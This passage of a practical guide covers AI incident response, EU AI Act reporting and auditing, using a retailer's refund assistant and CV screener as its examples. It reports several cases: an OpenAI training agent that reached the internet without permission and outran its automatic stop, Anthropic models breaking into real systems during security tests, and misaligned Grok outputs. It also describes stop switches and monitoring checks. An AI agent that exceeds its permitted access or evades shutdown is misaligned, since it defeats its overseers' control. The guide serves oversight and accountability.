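6. **Correct.** The engineer repairs the tool. Staff search the logs, find 38 wrong refusals in six days and write to those customers.
7. **Verify.** A colleague reruns the 38 conversations, along with older cases that the engineer didn't use for the repair.
8. **Learn.** The team adds the fault to its criteria and tests.

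Steps 3 and 4 have to overlap, because restoring an old version can overwrite the faulty one. Model suppliers follow a similar order. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the first warning may come from monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or the press. The next steps are triage, investigation, repair and, if needed, a retrospective.

### Severity levels fixed in advance

Nobody should have to decide during an incident how bad is bad enough. The retailer could agree on these levels beforehand:

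| Level | Triggers | Who may act without asking | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The assistant gives dangerous safety advice, shows a customer someone else's data or makes a payment that code should have blocked; the screener's scores change with an applicant's sex or ethnicity | Anyone on shift may stop the system | Stopped within 5 minutes of the alert |
| Serious | Three similar complaints about wrong decisions in a day; the running score reaches 20; more than 5% of a group fails the audit | The shift supervisor may disable a tool, restore the last version or send a group of cases to staff | Contained within 1 hour |
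| Minor | A single error that staff can put right the same day | The product's owner | Cause corrected within 5 working days |

Staff can observe most of these triggers without an investigation. If the serious level began at "more than 30 customers affected", the supervisor would have had to spend the morning counting customers before choosing a level. When two levels seem possible, staff should choose the higher one, which they can downgrade later.

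The retailer can let junior employees stop the assistant because a mistaken stop costs little. The assistant handles about 69 conversations an hour on average. At six minutes each, stopping it for an hour creates about seven hours of extra work, or €210. Restarting it after a critical incident is more dangerous, so the retailer should reserve that decision for the head of customer service.

### Ways to contain a fault

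*Deployment corrections*, an early framework by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), already treated emergency shutdown as one of a range of possible corrections. For the retailer, the main ones compare like this:

| Method | Suits | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the refund tool | Wrong payments | About 500 refunds a day wait for staff | The assistant may still promise refunds |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that the retailer's own change introduced | Recent improvements disappear | Old faults come back |
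| Send all cases to people | Unknown causes, when the shop must keep answering | About 167 hours of work a day, or 21 full shifts | Few retailers have the staff |
| Shut down | Severe or spreading harm | Nearly 1,700 conversations a day go unanswered | Customers with an urgent question find nobody |

The best measure is usually the narrowest one that certainly covers the fault. For the two-parcel orders, staff need to check only a handful of refusals a day. If nobody knows the cause, the retailer should start with a wide measure and narrow it as it learns more.

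Rolling back a change usually has drawbacks. Going back from version 41 of the system prompt to version 40 would bring back the wrong refusals of gift returns, so staff would have to review those again. Rolling back the prompt also doesn't help if the supplier's model has changed. After a shutdown, the chat window should still show the safety notices for recalled products and a telephone number.

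### Rehearsing and timing the stop

An automatic stop may fail when it is needed. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent in training that reached the internet without permission on 20 September 2026. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

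In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a faster method. A central system can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the stop acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay arises because those servers briefly store the last permission check. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a page about the system, adds that model output also stops if the central system fails.

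The 35 seconds cover only the last part of a response:

total time = detection + acknowledgement + decision + execution

In September, the first two took about 15 minutes. With the new system and an immediate decision, the agent would have run for just under 16 minutes instead of 162. At the retailer's average traffic, it would have handled about 18 conversations instead of 190. But if the employee had spent two hours looking for someone with the authority to decide, a 35-second switch would have saved little.

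The retailer can measure all four parts in a drill. Early one morning, a manager sends a false alert about a blocked payment, without warning the shift, and times what happens. Someone might acknowledge the alert after 2 minutes, spend 11 minutes finding out who is allowed to stop the assistant, and then stop it in 40 seconds. The payment records might show that refunds already queued kept going out for another 6 minutes. The retailer would then have missed its five-minute limit by about 15 minutes, mostly because of delays that a test of the switch alone would not have revealed.

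The retailer can also copy the design that stops output when the switch fails. The payment service could pay refunds only if it has received a "continue" signal within the last 30 seconds. The signal ends if someone presses the switch or a power cut disables it. A fault in the switch would therefore also delay legitimate refunds. The retailer should repeat the drill every quarter and after any change to the payment system.

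### Who must tell whom under the AI Act

The Act's rules on incidents cover high-risk systems, so they apply to the screener but not the assistant. Under Article 26(5), if a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

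The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer has to take over the provider's duty to report.

That duty comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did. The outer limits are:

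| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Article 73 doesn't specify which employee's knowledge counts, so the retailer should assume that a recruiter's does. If a recruiter notices a pattern on Friday and mentions it the following Wednesday, five of the 15 days may already have passed. A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

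A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third is the one that matters for recruitment. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, while the employer considers only those who pass. The duty to report therefore still applies when a recruiter uses the system's score to decide whom to reject.

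The Commission's draft would limit this category to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, because authorities could otherwise be overwhelmed by reports that need no action. The Act's definition contains no such limit, so a national authority or court might read it more broadly. Under the draft, the retailer probably wouldn't have to report a single wrong score, but it is unclear whether 12 women with wrongly low scores would count as a large scale. If a test shows that the screener favours men, filing an incomplete report is safer than spending two weeks arguing about the threshold.

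The two-day limit can also apply to a recruitment tool, because a widespread infringement includes one that the same operator commits in at least three member states at once. The retailer uses its screener only for Dutch jobs, but a vendor that sells a biased screener to employers in three member states could have two days to report it.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the Commission, such changes include updating software, changing settings, editing logs and disabling monitoring tools. An engineer who repairs the screener the same evening may therefore break the law, even if they mean well. The retailer should switch the screener off, have recruiters read the CVs themselves, save a complete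 copy of the system and inform the authority before changing anything.

Failing to report a serious incident carries the same maximum fine as breaching the other main duties on high-risk systems, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Authorities can order a system's recall or withdrawal within seven days of receiving a report.

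### When the reporting duties start

The European Commission had to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. That draft was still the current version in May 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final one by early December, so the 24-hour limits and the large-scale test could still change.

Lawmakers postponed Article 26 to 2 December 2027 but did not change the starting date of Article 73, which many copies still give as 2 August 2026. But Article 73, like the right to an explanation, covers only high-risk systems, so in practice the retailer has until December 2027 for both.

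The retailer's model supplier may have a separate duty, because Article 55 requires suppliers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that a prominent incident at OpenAI in July was reportable but that future ones may not be. A retailer shouldn't rely on regulators to pass on news about its supplier. It should ask for a contract that requires the supplier to tell it directly about faults affecting its service.

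### Data breaches and the people harmed

Some incidents also involve a personal data breach, in which a security failure exposes, loses or alters personal data. The GDPR gives the company 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, the company must also tell those people without undue delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours, but lawmakers haven't adopted the change.

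| Incident | AI Act report | Data breach notice |
|---|---|---|
| The screener scores women lower than equally qualified men | Probably, from December 2027 | No |
| The assistant shows a customer someone else's address | No | Yes, unless a risk is unlikely |
| An outsider downloads CVs and scores | Only if it also counts as a serious incident | Yes |
| The assistant refuses 38 valid returns | No | No |

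The retailer should run both investigations at the same time, because the 72-hour deadline may pass long before the 15-day one.

Article 73 requires a report to the authority but no message to the people harmed. The last row of the table requires neither, yet 38 customers have lost money they were owed. The retailer could write to each of them:

> On 3 March our AI system refused your return because it counted from the wrong delivery date. You were still within the returns period. We have extended your deadline by 30 days and attached a free return label. If the mistake caused you any other loss, you can reply to this message and a person will answer.

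When the screener goes wrong, affected applicants need more than a letter. Recruiters need to reread their applications without the scores before filling the jobs.

### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at the AI company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Users shared screenshots. The following evening, xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, that this broke company policy, and that whoever made the change had bypassed the existing review of prompt changes.

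It was the second such case in three months. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Soon after these remedies, late on 7 July, xAI released an update, and Grok began to post antisemitic messages and praise Hitler. The company noticed on the morning of 8 July but didn't switch off Grok's replies on X until about 3:13 that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. xAI blamed code that had added outdated instructions to the prompt, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

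Publishing the prompts helped somewhat. Outsiders could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it deleted the line on 8 July. But the outdated instructions apparently came from code, not the published file, so readers of that file couldn't see everything the model received. There is no sign that anyone bypassed the review again. The July change seems to have gone through the normal process, which failed to catch it. On this evidence, the monitoring team is the weakest remedy, since at least three hours passed between xAI noticing the posts and stopping them.

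The new checks were meant to stop employees from avoiding review, which is how the May change got in. A better check for the retailer would compare the instructions the model receives with the approved version. Software can calculate a fingerprint of the fixed instructions in every request and raise a critical alert if it doesn't match the approved version's fingerprint. This would catch a change by an employee who avoided review, or old text added by code, but not a harmful instruction that somebody had approved.

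### Turning an incident into a test

An incident is over when the retailer would notice the same fault again without relying on complaints. For the two-parcel orders, it can add three things:

| Addition | Content |
|---|---|
| Audit criterion | A conversation fails if the assistant counts the returns period from any date except the delivery of the item being returned |
| Test cases | Twenty saved orders with several deliveries, half returned in time and half too late, each in three wordings |
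| Escalation rule | Code sends every refusal on such an order to staff until 60 in a row have been correct |

By the rule of three, 60 refusals with no errors would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of refusals are wrong. A monthly sample of 600 conversations contains only about eight such orders (1.3%), so meeting the criterion requires software. Because delivery dates are ordinary data, a fixed rule can check every refusal.

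The team should also ask why its test set missed the fault. If none of the 400 saved gift returns came from an order with two parcels, the set probably lacks other unusual orders too, such as those paid for with two cards.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks ran into failures that the company's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

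### What incident databases miss

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020, depends on submissions and draws heavily on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 entries in it for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The rise could come from more failures, more use of AI or more journalists looking for such stories.

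Nobody knows what share of incidents these databases contain, but it is probably small. A wrongly refused €35 return doesn't make the news, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits and fines.

Events at the AI companies give some idea of the gap. In September 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported six incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Ten days later, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and described the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*). The two figures aren't comparable, because many of those episodes may have been harmless or duplicates.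 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents they had and where these affected the EU, so even the regulator lacked a complete count.

A team can still search the databases for faults to test against, but it can't use them to estimate how often a product like its own fails, or take an empty search result as evidence that a product is safe.

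According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the company investigates failed safeguards even if they caused no harm. The retailer could copy this by letting any employee open an incident record, including for a wrong payment that a filter blocked. Each record should give both the number of people who complained and the number affected, counted from the logs. In the two-parcel case, those numbers were 3 and 38.

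## Publishing documentation and letting outsiders check

Customers, business partners and regulators can't see the retailer's logs, audit files or incident records. They depend on what the retailer publishes, and they need some way to check it because the retailer can leave things out. The retailer is in the same position with its model supplier.

### What to obtain from the model supplier

Annex XII of the AI Act lists the minimum content of the documentation that the supplier must give the retailer under Article 53(1)(b). This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, maximum input and output size, and the type and origin of its training data. Suppliers may protect trade secrets, and most that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt.

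Annex XII does not require error rates, results by language or advance notice before a model changes or retires. The retailer has to look for these elsewhere or negotiate them into its contract:

| What the retailer needs | Where to get it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the supplier forbids | Acceptable use policy | Check both systems against it, especially the screener |
| Known weaknesses and test results | System card | Turn the relevant ones into test cases |
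| How long the supplier keeps inputs and outputs | Data processing agreement | Compare with the retailer's retention schedule |
| Safeguards missing from the programming interface | Written answer from the supplier | Add filters to cover the gaps |
| Notice of changes behind an unchanged name | Contract | Rerun the fixed test set |
| Notice of retirement | Supplier's retirement page and contract | Start testing a successor |

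Suppliers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have promised to answer requests for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The amount of notice a supplier gives before retiring a model is worth negotiating. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days for publicly released models. A retailer that audits once a month could audit the replacement model twice in that time, but would have no time left to fix any problems the second audit found.

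A system card is a supplier's report on a new model's abilities, weaknesses and safety tests. It covers the model without the retailer's prompt, documents and tools, so good results are weak evidence that the model will handle the retailer's refunds well. Any outside evaluation it includes may also be brief. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, contributed an evaluation to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. METR (2026) explains that it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text. The retailer should look for a similar account of how an evaluation was done before giving much weight to the words "independently evaluated".

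### What suppliers withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of large models disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data. Seven of the 13 wrote their own disclosure reports. For the other six, the researchers collected public information, using an AI agent to help them search. The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

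| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which can ask for documents before signing a contract.

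The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. It fell partly because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter, but companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture. Annex XII requires suppliers to give much of this information to companies like the retailer, though not to the public, so the retailer can still ask a low-scoring supplier for it.

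No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If a model has already seen the questions, its score may exaggerate how well it handles new ones. The retailer's own test set is therefore more valuable, provided the retailer doesn't publish it.

The retailer shouldn't choose a supplier by its total score. Of the indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough, Anthropic fell short on only two, but one was the policy on keeping and deleting data, which matters a great deal to a company that sends CVs to its supplier. The scores are also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models they were based on, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. The index is more useful as a list of questions to ask a supplier.

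### What the retailer owes to others

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. From December 2027, the retailer will need them for its screener. They must cover:

- the intended purpose, and the provider's name and contact details
- the level of accuracy, with the measures used to test it
- known circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
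- where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people
- how to interpret the output, and how people can oversee the system
- planned changes, maintenance and how to collect the logs.

These instructions are for deployers, not applicants. Since the retailer is both provider and deployer, it writes them for its own recruiters, and it would have to give them to any other retail chain that licensed the screener. Useful instructions might read: "The score compares a CV with the job description. It doesn't predict how well someone will do the job. If the CV is a scan, read it yourself, because the system often misses qualifications in scans."

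The assistant isn't high-risk, so the retailer must show customers the notice at the start of the chat but doesn't have to give them instructions under Article 13. Publishing a short description of the system is voluntary, but it gives customers, consumer groups and journalists specific claims to check.

### A two-page description of the refund assistant

The retailer could fill two pages under these headings:

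| Heading | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers questions about orders, deliveries and returns in our EU web shop. Issues refunds of up to €200 to the card used for the purchase. |
| Limits | Does not advise on product safety or decide who may pay in instalments. We have not yet measured its accuracy separately in Finnish. |
| Measured errors | In November 2026 we graded 600 conversations as the assistant handled them, before staff corrected anything. It made a mistake in 4% of gift returns (95% interval 2.0% to 7.7%), 3% of other returns (1.4% to 6.4%) and 0.5% of other conversations (0.1% to 2.8%). Weighted by how common each type is, this is about 1.3% of all conversations. |
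| Human review | Staff decide every refund above €200 and check every refusal of a gift return. In a test in October, they caught 35 of 50 errors that we had planted. |
| Changes | 28 May 2026: the assistant stopped asking for receipts for gifts, after we found that it was refusing valid returns. Later changes follow, with dates. |
| Contact | The head of customer service, with an email address. A person replies within five working days. If you disagree with the answer, you can contact your national consumer authority. |

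Separate error rates help customers returning gifts, because their risk of an error is three times the overall rate of 1.3%. The heading also has to make clear whether the retailer measured errors before or after human review, since a company could otherwise quote whichever figure looked better.

The retailer should commit in advance to publishing new figures every quarter and keeping the old ones online. If it published only after good audits, the page could mislead readers even if every number were true. The retailer also needs to withdraw a figure when a new version makes it obsolete, since an accuracy claim can break consumer law like any other advertising claim.

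The published documentation should leave out details that would help fraudsters, such as the daily refund total at which payments stop or the wording that triggers a filter. The retailer can give these details to an auditor and state publicly that such limits exist.

### Who checks, who pays and what a pass proves

People use the word "audited" for checks that differ widely in strength:

| Check | Who pays | Usual access | What a pass proves |
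|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The retailer, through salaries | Logs, staff and code | The assistant met the retailer's criteria in the sample, if the grades are honest |
| Hired auditor | The retailer, through a fee | Whatever the contract allows | The assistant met the agreed criteria on the agreed dates |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The retailer, through a fee to a certification body | Documents, interviews and examples of procedures in use | The retailer manages its AI systems in the way the standard requires |
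| Uninvited testing | A newspaper, university or nonprofit | What any customer can see | The testers' questions exposed no fault |

To certify a company, auditors first review its documents and then assess whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anyone who relies on it should read the scope printed on it, because a certificate for the retailer's customer-service department wouldn't cover the recruiters who use the screener. Even within that scope, a company could pass while 20% of gift returns fail, as long as it records that rate and follows its procedure for improving it.

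Auditors who depend on a client for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

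The retailer can copy part of this design. Its board, instead of the customer-service department, could choose the auditor and agree on a fixed fee for three years. It could also pay a second firm to regrade 50 of the auditor's conversations. These measures reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the retailer still decides whom to hire.

Uninvited testers don't have this conflict, but they may face legal threats if a company's terms forbid testing. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and legal protection for people who look for those flaws in good faith. The retailer could publish a policy that lets people test the assistant with their own orders, asks them to return any money they weren't owed, and names someone who will answer their reports.

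### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law requiring independent audits of automated decision tools. Since July 2023, the city has enforced its rule that employers may use an automated tool to help with hiring or promotion only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, but the employer or the vendor may pay for the audit.

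For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group. Suppose the retailer's screener scores 300 men and 300 women, and 165 men (55%) and 135 women (45%) score above the median. The impact ratio for women is

0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

The law sets no minimum ratio. Many American employers use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, so the retailer might treat 0.82 as acceptable. Yet if the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in 70 audits. The audit also doesn't measure how good the scores are. A tool that scored applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

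Few employers appear to have published anything. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and reported in 2024 that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or outweighs the other criteria, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that expects a bad result can conclude that a recruiter makes the decisions and skip the audit. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer broke the law or used a tool that the law doesn't cover.

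The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about such tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

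Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly here, since rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. The law would probably work better if every employer with such a tool had to register it, including those that consider themselves exempt. The department could then inspect a random sample. The AI Act's registration duty partly does this, because it also covers systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk.

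### What a reviewer can see with more access

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much a conclusion can depend on unpublished evidence. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models but kept a fuller version internal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the fuller version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They looked at whether the models might pursue goals that nobody intended and cause a catastrophe.

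METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw a fuller version of the report, and the examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

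The review was fairly limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's only changes were minor rewording, clarifications and an improvement to part of its method.

The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's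 early warning threshold. "Less than two" was a defensible summary of the estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two, which mattered for the early warning threshold.

Preparing for an outside reviewer can also expose faults before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August while collecting material for METR, in transcripts the first search had missed. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

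The retailer should therefore give its auditor the failed conversations as well as the failure rate. Twelve failures in 600 conversations could mean twelve wrong delivery dates, or eleven wrong dates and one case where the model told a customer to keep using a recalled heater.

### Whether testers examined the product people use

Outsiders can test a chatbot honestly and still examine a different system from the one people use. In October 2026 a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots about voting logistics before the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The share was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

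Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface. If so, the objection barely affects the finding. Testers can avoid this dispute by publishing results for each interface separately, with the model version, settings, date and full text of every question.

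The results from the developer interface are more relevant to the retailer because it builds its assistant on such an interface. It therefore can't assume that the assistant has the protections of the supplier's public chatbot.

Safeguards can also be missing from a channel that outsiders can't reach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. Someone who tested only the public product during that period could have found the filters working. An auditor should first ask for a list of every route to the model, including test accounts and staff tools, then try at least one request through each.

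### Levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish two strengths of opinion. With limited assurance, the auditor states that they found no sign of a problem. With reasonable assurance, which takes much more work, the auditor states that the claim being audited is correct in all important respects. Researchers have proposed similar scales for AI. In 2025 Homewood and colleagues described minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of an outside review of whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommended the first level as a starting point for developers of the most advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers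 among them.

These proposals concern the companies that train the models. For the retailer's assistant, a comparable scale might look like this:

| Level | What the auditor does | What a dishonest retailer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the criteria, grades and reports | Invented grades |
| 2 | Regrades 100 conversations from the retailer's sample | Failures left out of the sample |
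| 3 | Draws a new sample from the full log and compares the log with bank records | Conversations deleted from the log that involved no payment |
| 4 | Has constant access to the log and also poses as a customer without warning | Rare faults that neither the log nor the test purchases reveal |

The second level takes little work and is already quite effective. If 3% of the conversations the retailer passed should have failed, regrading 100 randomly chosen passes would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one of them. This takes about five hours. An auditor can vouch for the published error rate only from the third level up, because at the second the retailer still controls which conversations anyone sees.

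A scale of audit levels makes it harder to present a quick reading of documents as a thorough investigation. It could also mislead buyers who look only at the number. A level-3 audit of delivery questions provides no evidence about refunds, so the scope has to appear beside the level.

### Audits that lapse

An annual certificate suits a product that changes slowly, but Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the language model system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

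If every edit cancelled the audit, the retailer's would rarely last a month, and staff would have a reason to put off repairs. A workable rule has to separate changes by their likely effect:

| Change | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, higher refund limit, new country or new tool | The audit lapses until the auditor has examined the new version |
| Edit to the system prompt or returns policy | The audit stands if the fixed test set still passes and the auditor receives the results |
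| New colour for the chat window | None, if the notice is still legible |
| Failure rate above 5% in any group | The audit lapses, even if nobody changed anything |

The last condition covers supplier faults that never appear in the retailer's change record. The auditor could publish the statement on its own website and mark it as lapsed there, so the retailer can't leave an old one on display. None of this is standard practice yet, and the retailer would have to write it into the auditor's contract.

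### Do audits lend false credibility?

Critics argue that a weak audit is worse than none, because it reassures people without protecting them. In January 2021 the hiring software company HireVue publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler, a researcher who read the audit, wrote that it covered one narrow use and left out the assessments critics had objected to, including facial analysis. The audit may have been good work within its scope, but HireVue's publicity suggested a much broader result.

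Gyges (2026) makes a broader version of the charge against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a response to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In Gyges's view, an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

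METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. A reviewer that wanted only to please the company would be unlikely to publish that. METR also accepts no payment from Anthropic for such work, though it depends on the company for access. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR can publish an objection but can't make Anthropic act on it. Mökander and colleagues' proposal also leaves out how to ensure action after an audit.

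Access has since improved. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they published. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for a separate study of AI's effect on the company's research, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, which is far more than ten days of testing but still little for a company of Anthropic's size.

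Giving reviewers more access created a new problem, because the public can't see most of what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still freely share its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could or couldn't discuss. Redactions can be less extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text.

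Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor can verify only a definite claim, and AI companies make few standardised claims about the danger of losing control of their models. There are also no settled methods for measuring that danger. The objection is strong for that danger but much weaker for a refund assistant, because two people with the log and the returns policy can check a claim such as "The assistant wrongly refused fewer than 3% of returns in November".

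The retailer has more modest reasons for secrecy. Its logs contain customers' addresses, publishing its fraud limits would help thieves, and each additional person with access increases the risk that CVs will leak. Auditors can work on the retailer's premises with read-only accounts and take away only their grades. They can leave fraud limits out of the public version of their report if they state there what kind of information is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. A regulator can receive the full text.

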